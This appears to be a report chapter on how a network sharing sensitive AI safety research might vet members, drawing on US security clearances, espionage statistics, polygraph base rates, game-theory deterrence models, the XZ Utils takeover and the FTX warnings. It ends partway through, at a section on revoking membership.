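To apply for a US clearance, a person needs an agency, or a contractor with classified work, to sponsor them for a particular job. Applicants must also normally be US citizens, which excludes many AI researchers. Intelligence agencies begin the clearance process only after making a conditional job offer, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process*.

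The applicant then completes Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Deliberately giving a false answer is a federal crime. Investigators compare the answers with credit, police and government records, and for higher clearances they also interview people who know the applicant. Some agencies add a polygraph ("lie detector") test or a psychological examination.

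The depth of the investigation depends on the job. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, describes three new tiers. The low tier is for jobs without sensitive duties, the moderate tier covers Secret clearances, and the high tier covers Top Secret clearances and intelligence that agencies restrict further. In April 2026, the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards, and the others are due to follow by September 2027. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of federal background investigations.

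Next, an official called an adjudicator reads the file and applies 13 national guidelines. Under what DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021) calls the "whole-person concept," the adjudicator weighs favorable and unfavorable information from a person's past and present to decide whether they are an acceptable security risk. An old debt or a single arrest therefore doesn't decide the outcome by itself.

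A clearance makes someone eligible to see classified information, but the need-to-know rule limits them to what their task requires. The rule is hard to enforce against people who run the computers. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, notes that Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden both worked with intelligence and information systems and held high-level clearances. Each passed huge numbers of classified documents to people who intended to publish them.

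For decades the government reinvestigated cleared people every several years. It has now largely replaced this with continuous vetting, in which automated searches of public and government records alert security staff to events such as an arrest. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform. Investigators have to follow up the issues that the alerts flag, and the backlog tripled that spring from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

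Clearances are also portable in principle. Within the defense department, a new office can accept a worker's existing clearance in about two days. However, the intelligence agencies warn applicants that already having a clearance may not speed up the process. Informal research networks have no equivalent, so each group has to check a newcomer from scratch, even if another group has already checked them carefully.

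Britain's developed vetting, which people need for frequent, unsupervised access to Top Secret material, also begins with a sponsor, a questionnaire and record checks. The main difference is that it depends heavily on a long interview with a trained vetting officer, who asks about money, relationships and private habits, and it doesn't routinely include a polygraph.

### Numbers and waiting times

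On October 1, 2022, about 5.4 million people were eligible for access to classified information or for a sensitive federal job, and about 5 million of them worked for the Defense Department or its contractors. An older official count, which covers only people with clearances, fell from 5.1 million in 2013 to 4.25 million in 2015, when about 1.36 million people held Top Secret clearances, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*.

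Published waiting times vary depending on which cases are included and when measurement starts. The contractor figures below come from the trade publication ClearanceJobs, and the others come from the Performance Accountability Council.

| What the figure measures | Secret level | Top Secret level |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary decision that lets someone start work, April–June 2026 | about 11 days | about 24 days |
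| Investigation alone, all cases, April–June 2026 | 57 days | 82 days |
| Whole process, fastest 90% of cases, January–March 2026 | about 85 days | about 148 days |
| Whole process, defense contractors, latest figures | 197 days | 243 days |

A contractor waits 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, and 126 of those days pass after the investigation is finished, while the file awaits a decision. Investigations have become much faster. By the older measure, which leaves out the slowest tenth, the average Top Secret investigation fell from 157 days in summer 2025 to 67 in spring 2026. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official who said the agency was trying to have AI make "little tiny decisions" and pass them up to a human. The spring 2026 averages suggest that few complete cases take only hours yet.

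About 80% of people going through federal vetting of all kinds can start work before the final decision, although only about half of agencies reported data for that figure. The government accepts some risk of admitting the wrong people because leaving jobs unfilled also does harm. Delay would be a bigger problem for a network guarding a training method that a rival may rediscover within months, since the method could be obsolete before the investigators finished.

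### What the guidelines cover

The director of national intelligence sets the 13 guidelines in *Security Executive Agent Directive 4* (SEAD 4), in force since June 2017. The Department of Energy's *Adjudicative Guidelines for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Information* explains the reasoning behind them, which is that the self-discipline and integrity of the person who holds secrets protect those secrets better than any amount of policing could. The guidelines fall roughly into four groups, based on the four things vetting must establish.

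| What vetting must establish | Guidelines that bear on it | Examples of what counts against an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Good intentions | Allegiance to the United States; foreign preference; criminal conduct | Acting in another country's interest; a pattern of lawbreaking |
| Discretion | Handling protected information; personal conduct; alcohol consumption | Past leaks; lies on the questionnaire; heavy drinking |
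| Judgment about what is dangerous | None directly | None directly |
| Resistance to pressure and theft | Foreign influence; finances; sexual behavior; drugs; psychological conditions; outside activities; use of information technology | Relatives whom a foreign government could threaten; unpaid debts; conduct that invites blackmail; getting around computer security |

Adjudicators worry about debt because a person who owes a lot may be tempted to sell secrets, and about illegal drug use because it can impair judgment and suggests that a person ignores rules they dislike. Hiding a problem is often worse than the problem itself. An adjudicator can excuse a debt that the applicant is paying off, but an applicant who conceals a debt has shown that they will deceive the people responsible for security. Adjudicators also consider an applicant's associations, which weighed heavily in the 1954 hearing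 after which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance.

The guidelines assess intentions by loyalty to a country, but a network for sharing sensitive AI research needs to assess whether someone would help a dangerous method spread. An official who thinks the United States must win a race to build powerful AI could meet all 13 guidelines and still want American companies to have a faster way to train models.

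Security clearance doesn't check whether people can judge which research is dangerous, because most people who handle classified material hardly need that skill. Authorized officials decide what is secret, and the documents carry markings that everyone else must respect. Alignment researchers have no such officials. A cleared person who would never take a marked file home may talk freely about an unmarked training trick, because they have learned from years of handling classified papers to look for a marking.

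### How many spies had clearances?

The government doesn't publish an error rate for clearances, and its statistics on simpler matters are poor. GAO checked 305 figures from seven agencies and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete. Officials told GAO that they used the data to judge progress only on speed. The Performance Accountability Council rates its own management of risk as "poor", but its measures for this count how many people are enrolled in continuous vetting, not how often vetting stops somebody who would have done harm.

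The best evidence comes from people who got caught. In 1985 the authorities arrested eleven Americans for espionage, including John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for about 20 years. The Defense Department responded by founding a research center, PERSEREC, to study why people betray secrets. Its first report on spies, *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992), covered 117 people. The fourth, by Herbig, covered 209, including leakers and people who broke export laws as well as ordinary spies.

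When they began, 138 of the 209 held a clearance, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. Of the 138, 95 were cleared at Top Secret or above. Many of the 62 also depended on somebody's clearance. Twenty-one had an accomplice with access to classified material, and ten relied on what they remembered from earlier access.

People usually need access to classified information to betray it, so the fact that most of those who do so held clearances doesn't show that clearances fail. A fairer measure divides the number of cleared spies by the whole cleared population. Herbig's most recent group contains 37 people who held clearances when they began spying, between 1990 and 2015. That is between one and two a year, or about one a year for every three million cleared people, using the 2015 total of 4.25 million.

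The true rate must be higher, because some spies are never caught. Even a rate a hundred times higher, about 0.003% a year, would be far below the 0.1% used earlier as the lowest leak rate for a member of a research network. But the research network figure also counts private disclosures, such as an alignment researcher telling a partner about a secret training method, which is the kind of leak Conjecture feared. An official who tells a spouse about a classified project will probably never appear in an espionage database.

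The low rate also doesn't show how much the investigations contributed, because nobody knows how many rejected applicants would have become spies if they had been given access to secrets.

### When the motive comes later

*A Guide to the Psychology of Espionage* (2014) distinguishes people who already intend to spy when an organization hires them, and hide it, from people who decide to spy later, when their circumstances make it seem reasonable or even attractive. It describes the second group as more common. Herbig's age data fit this, since half of the people who began spying since 1990 were 40 or older and none were under 20. Many had presumably passed their first checks long before they intended to spy.

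Their motives help to explain why a check at the start misses them. According to *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014), Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979, listed the motives as money, ideology, coercion and ego. Herbig's team used public records to code one or more motives for each person. Since 1990, 28% of the motives they recorded have been money, 22% divided loyalties, 16% a wish to please someone, 15% resentment, usually over treatment at work, and 13% a desire for recognition.

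The guidelines cover money and foreign loyalty at length. They are much weaker on resentment and vanity, which may appear only after a missed promotion and leave nothing in a police or credit record. Continuous vetting helps catch money and loyalty problems that develop later, such as mounting debts. A manager who knows the person well is probably better than a database at noticing resentment or vanity, so small research groups have an advantage if their members are willing to speak up.

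Coercion, by contrast, was the sole or main motive of only five of the 209, all of whom began before 1980. Perhaps investigators have become good at keeping out people vulnerable to blackmail, or perhaps blackmail was never a common way to recruit Americans. The data can't show which is true because they don't include anyone the vetting kept out.

### James Fondren's second clearance

James Fondren retired from the US Air Force as a lieutenant colonel in the 1990s and tried to start a consulting business. At a country club in Houma, Louisiana, he met Tai Shen Kuo, a furniture importer with business in China. Kuo suggested that Fondren write opinion papers for a friend he described as an academic in Hong Kong, but the friend worked for the Chinese government.

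Kuo was the consulting business's only client and paid between $800 and $1,500 for each paper. He also took Fondren to China, where they played golf and went on a boat trip with the contact. Fondren and the contact exchanged dozens of emails afterwards.

In 2001 Fondren returned to government work as deputy director of the US Pacific Command's Washington liaison office and regained a Top Secret clearance. He stopped emailing the contact directly and continued through Kuo. By 2008 he had written about 30 papers, some of which contained Confidential or Secret information.

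The guidelines on foreign influence and outside activities are meant to catch someone whose business has a foreign friend as its only customer. Yet the government restored Fondren's access four years after the payments began, and routine vetting did not expose him later either. The FBI found Kuo's name in the address books of an engineer it was investigating in California and began following Kuo. When agents arrested Kuo in February 2008, he was staying at Fondren's house. They arrested Fondren the next year, and a jury later convicted him.

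Fondren may not have thought of himself as a spy at first. He began with harmless-sounding opinion pieces and added more sensitive material as the requests grew. An alignment researcher who consults for an investor or a foreign institute could do the same without ever clearly deciding to betray anyone. A questionnaire that asks about foreign intelligence services may not prompt such a person to mention a friend they play golf with.

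### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

One possible way to catch people like Fondren, if ordinary checks miss them, is to test everybody for deception. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council worked out what would happen if an agency gave the polygraph to 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. It assumed a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that if one spy and one innocent employee are picked at random, the spy will look more suspicious 90% of the time. The council thought real screening would probably be less accurate.

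The examiner still has to choose how suspicious a result must be before an employee fails. The council compared two settings.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Innocent employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Set to spare innocent employees | 2 | 39 | 8 |

At the first setting, the test catches eight of the ten spies but wrongly fails 16% of the 9,990 other employees. Only about one in 200 of the 1,606 employees who fail is a spy. An agency that dismissed them all would lose nearly a sixth of its staff and still employ two spies. At the second setting, nearly all the innocent employees pass, but so do eight of the ten spies.

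The rarity of spies makes the problem of false admissions and false exclusions much worse. In the invented pool used earlier, 20 of 1,000 candidates would leak. The same test at the first setting would flag 16 of them along with 157 sound candidates, so about one flagged person in eleven would be a leaker. That share is higher than for spies only because leakers are more common in the invented pool.

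A failed test could still be a useful reason to look more closely. If the agency gave the 1,606 people a second, unrelated check of equal quality, about six spies and 256 innocent employees would fail again. Detectives could investigate that many people, provided that the second check really is independent and nobody treats the first failure as proof. The two checks together would still miss about four of the ten spies, and the agency might trust those four more for having passed.

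A spy can prepare for the polygraph, as Ana Montes did. Marta Velazquez, a fellow student already working for Cuba, recruited her in the 1980s, and in 1985 the two traveled secretly to Cuba for training that included practice polygraphs. Montes then joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, passed one of its polygraph tests in 1994, and became its top intelligence official on Cuba. She passed secrets to Cuba for 17 years before her arrest in September 2001. Unlike Fondren, she intended to spy before she was hired, so a perfect check at hiring would have stopped her.

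### Does the process deter people?

Defenders of clearances can reply that most of the benefit is deterrence, which counts of caught spies don't measure. Some people with bad intentions never apply because they expect the investigation to expose them. Others get a clearance and are tempted to spy years later, but don't because they fear prison.

The reply is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The Performance Accountability Council reports that many otherwise qualified candidates have given up on government jobs rather than go through vetting. That is evidence of self-selection, but these were people the government wanted to hire, and the paperwork and the wait put them off. Someone who plans to sell secrets has more reason to sit through a year of delay. In 1985 Edward Buchanan, a student in Air Force training, offered to sell secrets to East Germany and the Soviet Union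 before he had any. Investigators learned that he planned to start spying once he received his Top Secret clearance.

The National Research Council accepted that polygraph tests may discourage some wrongdoing and prompt confessions if employees believe the tests work. These benefits depend more on the tests' reputation than on their accuracy, so the council probably weakened them by publishing its own table.

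Herbig found that convicted spies have become more likely to go to prison, though their sentences have become shorter. Of those who began spying before 1980, 22% received no prison sentence, compared with 4% of those who began since 1990. Spying also pays badly, and 68% of the recent group received no money. Although these figures would discourage a sensible person who knew them, a majority of the recent group volunteered. Almost a quarter of those whose first approach is known contacted a foreign embassy, even though the press has widely reported that the FBI watches embassies for such visitors. These spies are the people whom the threat of punishment failed to stop, so we can't tell from their cases how many others it did stop.

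The penalties also don't depend on holding a clearance. The main US espionage laws date from 1917 and don't mention classification, and courts have imprisoned people who never had a clearance. A clearance adds a formal warning, a signed promise and a career to lose. These protect classified information far better than they protect anything else the holder hears. A cleared official who learned an alignment team's unpublished training method from a friend and repeated it to another friend at an AI company would probably be breaking a promise rather than a secrecy law.

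## How well reputation holds up against opportunists

When no secrecy law applies, someone who breaks a promise to keep research private mainly risks their reputation, meaning what others in the field believe about their past conduct. Conjecture relied on that risk to restrain outsiders. This risk matters most for opportunists, who behave as good members only until they would gain more from betrayal.

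A member who carelessly mentions a secret project at a party gains nothing and never decided to leak, so threatening a harsher penalty may not help much. A member who sincerely changes their mind about AI may come to think a dangerous method should be public, but they can say so openly, as the founders of Mechanize did with their own doubts about AI risk. Opportunists appear loyal until they betray the network. Some, like many spies who held security clearances, don't plan to betray anyone when they join, and a member who has never had a tempting offer may not know how they would respond to one.

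### When betrayal pays

Economists study this problem with repeated games, models in which people deal with one another year after year and can punish bad conduct later. Suppose a year of membership is worth *v* to a member, counting the drafts they read, the collaborators they meet and the jobs they hear about. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be how much they care about next year compared with this one. A member expelled at the end of this year loses δ*v* next year, δ²*v* the year after, and so on, for a total of δ*v*/(1−δ).

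A traitor gains *G* once and loses all those future years only if the network catches and expels them, which happens with probability *q*. Betrayal therefore doesn't pay if

*G* ≤ *q* · δ*v*/(1−δ).

The table gives the largest gain that the threat of expulsion can deter, measured in years of membership (*v* = 1).

| Weight on next year (δ) | Certain to be caught | 30% chance | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
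| 0.9 | 9 | 2.7 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

The same limits apply to a member who would sell one secret every year until caught, because the member faces the same choice each year.

If membership is worth $100,000 a year to a patient member (δ = 0.9) who has a 30% chance of being caught, the threat of expulsion deters them from accepting offers of up to $270,000. Even certain detection would raise that limit only to $900,000. A company that expected a training method to save it $50 million in computing could easily pay $5 million for it.

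The weight a member gives to next year (δ) depends on their patience and on how likely they think the network is to still matter by then. Someone who discounts next year by only 5%, but sees an even chance that the network won't matter by then, has a δ of about 0.48. With a 30% chance of being caught, their limit is roughly a quarter of a year's membership. Many people join AI safety networks because they expect AI to change the world soon, and this expectation also makes them care less about their standing in the network five years from now. Anyone about to retire or change careers also has less reason to care about their future standing.

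Expelling people on weak suspicion doesn't fix this. If the network also expels one in 20 honest members by mistake each year, members can expect fewer future years in the network from behaving well. The limit of 2.7 then falls to about 1.6, assuming the chance of expulsion after a betrayal stays at 30%.

The formula leaves out conscience, friendship and lawsuits. Most people would refuse to sell a friend's secret even for far more than these limits. The formula describes the few who would sell, and a gatekeeper usually can't tell who they are.

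### Imitating a trustworthy person

If the threat of expulsion is too weak, the network has to recognize opportunists before it admits them. *Trust as Type Detection* (Bacharach and Gambetta, 2001) treats trust as a problem of working out what type of person one is dealing with. An untrustworthy person who knows which signs a gatekeeper looks for has a reason to copy them, a tactic called signal mimicry.

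An impostor gains from faking a sign of trustworthiness only if faking it costs less than the stolen secret is worth. Two years of unpaid help might cost $200,000 in lost earnings, which would deter someone hoping to make $150,000 from a secret but not someone expecting $5 million. A sign that works well for ordinary drafts may therefore be useless for protecting a network's most valuable secret.

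People also behave differently when they know they are being judged. *Signs and (counter)signals of trustworthiness* (Gambetta and Székely, 2014) describes an experiment in which people first divided money with someone who had no say in the split. They didn't know that others would later see the result when deciding whether to trust them. Once they knew, they could make a second division, which the others would also see. Most of those who had been very generous or very mean the first time chose not to. Those in between were the most likely to divide again, many of them to avoid being mistaken for the mean ones. A gatekeeper should therefore prefer evidence from before the candidate had any reason to impress a network, though a patient impostor may have started building a reputation earlier than the gatekeeper thinks.

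In the model in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013), how often impostors try to deceive people depends on how much those people care about catching them, not on how much the impostors want to succeed. With moderately accurate checks, these attempts can be rare even when the stakes are extreme.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a check takes a gatekeeper 1 unit of effort and always exposes an impostor, while an unnoticed impostor does the gatekeeper harm equal to 50 units. Checking is worth the effort only if more than one candidate in 50 is an impostor. The share of impostors settles at around 2%, because below that the gatekeeper stops checking and more impostors try, and above it the gatekeeper checks everyone and they give up. A bigger prize for impostors makes the gatekeeper check more often but doesn't change their share. If an unnoticed impostor did 500 units of harm,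 the share would settle at around 0.2%.

How carefully gatekeepers check people depends on what they themselves stand to lose. A researcher who emails a dangerous draft to the wrong person may be embarrassed, but most of the harm falls on strangers. The researcher will therefore probably check too little, and impostors can anticipate this.

### Making newcomers pay dues

Reputation is weaker still if a person can discard a bad one. In *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick studied this problem on the internet, where people can create a new identity with almost no effort or expense. A cheat can drop a ruined name and return under a new one, so other people can't tell an honest newcomer from a returning cheat.

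One answer is for established members to withhold trust from every newcomer for a while, so that anyone who cheats and changes names has to earn trust again. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other convention can sustain significantly more cooperation in their model, where many players meet at random, have limited lifespans, can change identities, and occasionally make mistakes.

Honest newcomers also bear the dues, which must be larger when betrayal is more tempting. If a caught member can start again next year under a new name, that member loses only the dues. With δ at 0.9 and a 30% chance of being caught, deterring a betrayal worth half a year of membership requires dues worth nearly two years of membership. Friedman and Resnick also considered entry fees, which exclude people who would gain little from joining, and free identities that each person can obtain only once.

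Most AI researchers work under their real names and have degrees and former colleagues, so they can't easily take on a new identity, though some people in online communities use pseudonyms. Someone can also escape a bad reputation by moving to another network if the old one doesn't tell anyone why they left. Friedman and Resnick found that a community is worse off whenever people can choose whether their reputation follows them.

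### Two years of help for XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free compression program that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch on October 29, 2021, and later sent more.

In April 2022 a person called Jigar Kumar began to complain that one of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting, although Collin had accepted four others. Another stranger, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained a related version of the program. Collin apologized for being slow and later explained that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Kumar and Ens kept pressing him to hand the project to someone else. On June 29 Collin told them that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

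By the end of December 2022, fourteen months after the first patch, Jia Tan could change the program directly. In March 2023 Jia Tan published a release and arranged to receive bug reports from an automated Google testing service. The journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of the complainers' email addresses appeared nowhere else online, even in stolen data. The complainers were probably invented to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control.

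Jia Tan earned much of this trust with dull work. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), a study of the attack, found that Jia Tan contributed mainly to documentation and translation rather than to the program's code. Jia Tan gradually took over a maintainer's chores and dealt more actively with the community than Collin did. Jia Tan also wrote more than 500 patches across several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025).

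In February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor that would let the attacker run any command on an affected machine without logging in. Jia Tan and a helper called Hans Jansen then urged Linux distributions to adopt the new version. It had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora when a developer, Andres Freund, found the backdoor on March 28, about a month after the version's release.

Collin based his opinion of Jia Tan on direct experience rather than a chain of vouchers, and most of what he had seen was helpful. But he had only seen how Jia Tan behaved when there was little to gain from behaving badly, when an opportunist would also behave well.

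When exposed, the attacker lost little more than a name, so the only real deterrent was the work they had to do first. If a skilled programmer costs $200,000 a year, a figure invented for illustration, 2.6 years of work comes to about half a million dollars. A government or a large criminal group might consider that cheap for a way into a great many computers. The work also helped the attack succeed, because Collin was overworked and needed a reliable assistant. A small alignment team short of engineers would welcome the same kind of help.

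Programmers have drawn two lessons from the case. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) describes an industry meeting where one participant's policy was to assume that any change to a program might be malicious, whoever sent it, and others agreed. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a government meeting stressed knowing who had built the software and whether to trust them. Only the second lesson is much use for sharing research, because Freund caught the attacker by examining the program, and a person who reads a secret draft and passes it on leaves nothing to examine.

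Formal rules may help against the social pressure. In April 2024, *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) described a similar takeover attempt at the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects. According to The Record, nobody who contacted the foundation got privileged access, and the project had security policies. But these attackers had not spent two years making themselves useful, so the foundation faced a much easier test than Collin did.

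### The warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried

Unlike Jia Tan, Sam Bankman-Fried had a bad reputation among some of his former colleagues years before his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, failed in November 2022. The judge who sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud said that customers had lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026 (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

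Few people had better standing in effective altruism than Sam Bankman-Fried. He met William MacAskill in 2013 as a student, and MacAskill persuaded him to take a well-paid job and give the money away. According to *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, a 2024 review on the EA Forum, his early gifts made up at least a tenth of what the careers charity 80,000 Hours raised in its first six years. He also sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism and worked there briefly. He showed his commitment through these sacrifices before he was rich.

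In 2017 Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, with money from EA donors and a staff of mostly effective altruists. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) reports that four executives asked him to resign in April 2018. In a document prepared for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence and of misreporting numbers, and wrote that he would lie for his own gain. He refused, and the four left, along with about half of the 30 employees.

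TIME's sources said that Bankman-Fried's co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, and others warned several of the movement's leaders about him, including MacAskill, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and Nick Beckstead, who later ran Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. The sources said the leaders played down the warnings or treated them as one side's word against the other's. Bankman-Fried left the centre's board in 2019 but kept MacAskill's support. When Elon Musk asked MacAskill in 2022 whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" and added that Bankman-Fried was very dedicated to the long-term future of humanity. This vouched for Bankman-Fried's intentions, but his former colleagues had mostly complained about his honesty.

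*Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024) gives a different account. MacAskill writes that the people who left described Bankman-Fried as reckless and a bad manager, and expected Alameda to fail. Instead, Alameda and FTX became very successful and won backing from leading investment firms. This suggested that the critics had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured, and some of the critics thought so too. One former employee wrote that saying anything harsher by 2022 would have felt like a failure to learn from events. Others accepted grants from Bankman-Fried's fund or traded on FTX. The complaints MacAskill lists include none about ethics, but TIME reported that Mac Aulay had raised her concerns about honesty with him directly. The public record doesn't show which account is right.

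Success is poor evidence of honesty, because a dishonest business can grow faster than an honest one. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this point while criticizing his own judgment of Sam Bankman-Fried in *A personal reflection on SBF* (Soares, 2023). Several of his friends had bad experiences at Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Soares had heard that Bankman-Fried was ruthless and broke informal agreements, but also believed that he wanted to do good. Soares treated these as conflicting evidence and remained undecided, although both could easily be true of one person. He didn't press for details, partly because he thought a friend had signed an agreement not to criticize the firm. The friend had already told other people in the community, to no effect.

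Money made people less willing to share bad news. Bankman-Fried's fund gave more than $160 million to effective-altruist causes in under nine months of 2022. A former colleague told TIME that his influence had discouraged people from speaking out, especially if they hoped to work for EA organizations. One commenter under MacAskill's post argued that critics' return to FTX proved nothing, because staying close to FTX meant staying close to money. Another commenter had privately estimated in late 2021 that FTX customers faced a 10% yearly risk of losing their funds. That person thought the cause would be hacking or bad investments rather than fraud, found others too busy or too nervous to discuss the risk, and lost some savings when FTX failed.

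The 2024 review also cites a New Yorker report about a private chat group for EA leaders. In July 2022 a member reportedly warned the group that someone in government was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. A participant recalled little response beyond thanks. MacAskill said he didn't remember seeing the warning.

### What the inquiries found

Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that included the Centre for Effective Altruism, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud. The charity announced this in its *EV updates* (2023) but published no further details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. It paid the FTX bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its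 foundation in 2022.

Testimony at the trial supports Mintz's finding. Three insiders who had pleaded guilty testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew of the fraud, according to Halperin (2023), a lawyer at Mintz. Britain's Charity Commission was satisfied that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's assets and resolve conflicts of interest.

None of this shows whether leaders should have listened to the warnings. Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from the charity's board, said some leaders had ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person, and afterwards showed no interest in reform or investigation. Zach Robinson, who ran the charity's American arm, does not think another inquiry would help. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024), he says he thinks the people with the most to reveal have little reason to cooperate, and notes that the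 Mintz inquiry and related legal work had already cost more than $750,000.

Robinson writes that the charity now checks the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000 and gives more weight to judgments of character. When it vets board candidates, it contacts former colleagues it has chosen itself as well as the references the candidates name. He doubts that the donor checks would have uncovered the fraud, and thinks that doing so would have taken at least an expert financial audit.

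### Did reputation fail, or did nobody consult it?

Some leaders heard about Bankman-Fried's reputation among his former colleagues, but nobody had the job of collecting and comparing the reports, and the movement had no procedure for deciding what to do about them. Each person had heard a few of the reports, often in confidence, and many assumed that somebody else was looking into the matter.

A better procedure would probably not have exposed the fraud. Prosecutors date its start to 2019, after the Alameda split. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, by an early Alameda employee, points out that people who left before FTX existed couldn't have known first-hand what it later did with customers' money. The professional investors who backed FTX also missed the fraud.

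The warnings would have justified the smaller step of no longer vouching for him. A gatekeeper can decline to recommend someone whose former colleagues say he lies, even without proof of a crime. For a network that shares dangerous research, a credible report of that kind should usually be enough to delay access while someone looks into it.

Wealth like Bankman-Fried's can also lower *q*, the chance in the repeated-game formula that the network both catches a traitor and acts on it. A group that depends on one member's money, talent or fame may notice misconduct and let it pass. If it expels every ordinary member it catches but only one star in five, a 30% chance of discovery becomes a 6% chance of expulsion for a star. The limit for a patient star then falls from 2.7 years of membership to about half a year. The members who could do the most damage may therefore have the least to fear from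 exposure.

### Traders and diamond dealers

Reputation has worked well in some settings where the temptation to cheat was strong. In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, the economic historian Avner Greif (1993) studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They shipped goods to agents in distant ports, who could easily have kept part of the proceeds. Using letters that survived in a Cairo synagogue, Greif argued that the merchants hired agents from within their own group and refused to deal with anyone who had cheated a member.

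In about 1055 the traders learned that an agent in Jerusalem had apparently embezzled a merchant's money. Those as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he compensated the victim. An agent who stole from one merchant therefore risked losing his business with all of them, which makes *v* much larger than the value of a single client.

Historians disagree about how much reputation did to keep the merchants honest. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, argue that the merchants also used courts, and that the letters contain little evidence of collective boycotts. Greif has defended his reading. The letters are better evidence that a trader's reputation mattered than that it was enough by itself.

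*Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), by the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein, describes a modern case, New York's diamond dealers, who often made large deals on a handshake and took their disputes to arbitrators at their own club instead of to court. If a dealer refused to pay what the arbitrators ordered, the club could post the dealer's picture and pass the news to diamond exchanges in other countries. This could end a dealer's career, since the work depended on other dealers' trust.

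These groups had several advantages over an AI research network. A merchant whose money didn't arrive knew something was wrong and knew which agent had handled the goods. Members could name the cheat to everyone without making the loss worse. They expected the trade to continue for decades, often within the same families, and a cheat couldn't easily earn as good a living outside the group. The dealers also had arbitrators to decide who was telling the truth, so a bad reputation didn't depend only on rumor.

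An AI network has few of these advantages. When a secret training method leaks, its owners still have it, so nothing goes missing. A rival that starts using the method will probably keep quiet about it, and even if the owners find out, the rival's engineers may have discovered it themselves. Perhaps 30 people knew the secret, and publicly accusing one of them might reveal it. If the owners have a 30% chance of noticing a leak, a 20% chance of then identifying the right person, and an 80% chance of acting on that knowledge, the leaker has about a 5% chance of being punished. At that rate, expulsion deters a patient member from betrayals worth up to about five months of membership. For an equally patient diamond dealer with a 95% chance of being caught, it deters thefts worth up to eight and a half years of trade.

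Losing a place in the network may also cost a researcher little, because a company that wants the secret may want the researcher too.

Research networks could still use some of the traders' methods. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models medieval fairs where a private judge kept records of unpaid judgments. Merchants could pay the judge to look up a stranger before dealing with them, and only those who had done so could bring a complaint if the stranger cheated. This gave every merchant a selfish reason to check a stranger's record, whereas nobody in effective altruism had such a reason to check Bankman-Fried's. A research network could similarly agree to investigate a leak only for members who had asked a coordinator about the recipient before sharing.

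A network can also reduce what a member could gain by betraying it. If a method works only when three components are combined, and a different person holds each one, no member has the whole method to sell. This also means that no member can check the whole method for mistakes. A rival would pay little for ordinary drafts, so the threat of losing colleagues' trust may already be enough to deter members from selling them.

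## How membership is revoked

A network that catches a member leaking secrets can stop sharing new ones with them, but it can't take back what they already know. Suppose a network shares ten sensitive findings a year with each member, and each finding stays dangerous for three years. A member removed after five years knows 30 findings that are still dangerous. That number falls to 20 after one year and to zero after three.

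Expulsion also removes one of the member's reasons to stay quiet, because they no longer have a membership to lose, and it may make them angry. They are still bound by conscience and contracts, and may hope to join another network. But a network that expels someone harshly over a small lapse could provoke a much larger leak.

### Six ways to lose access

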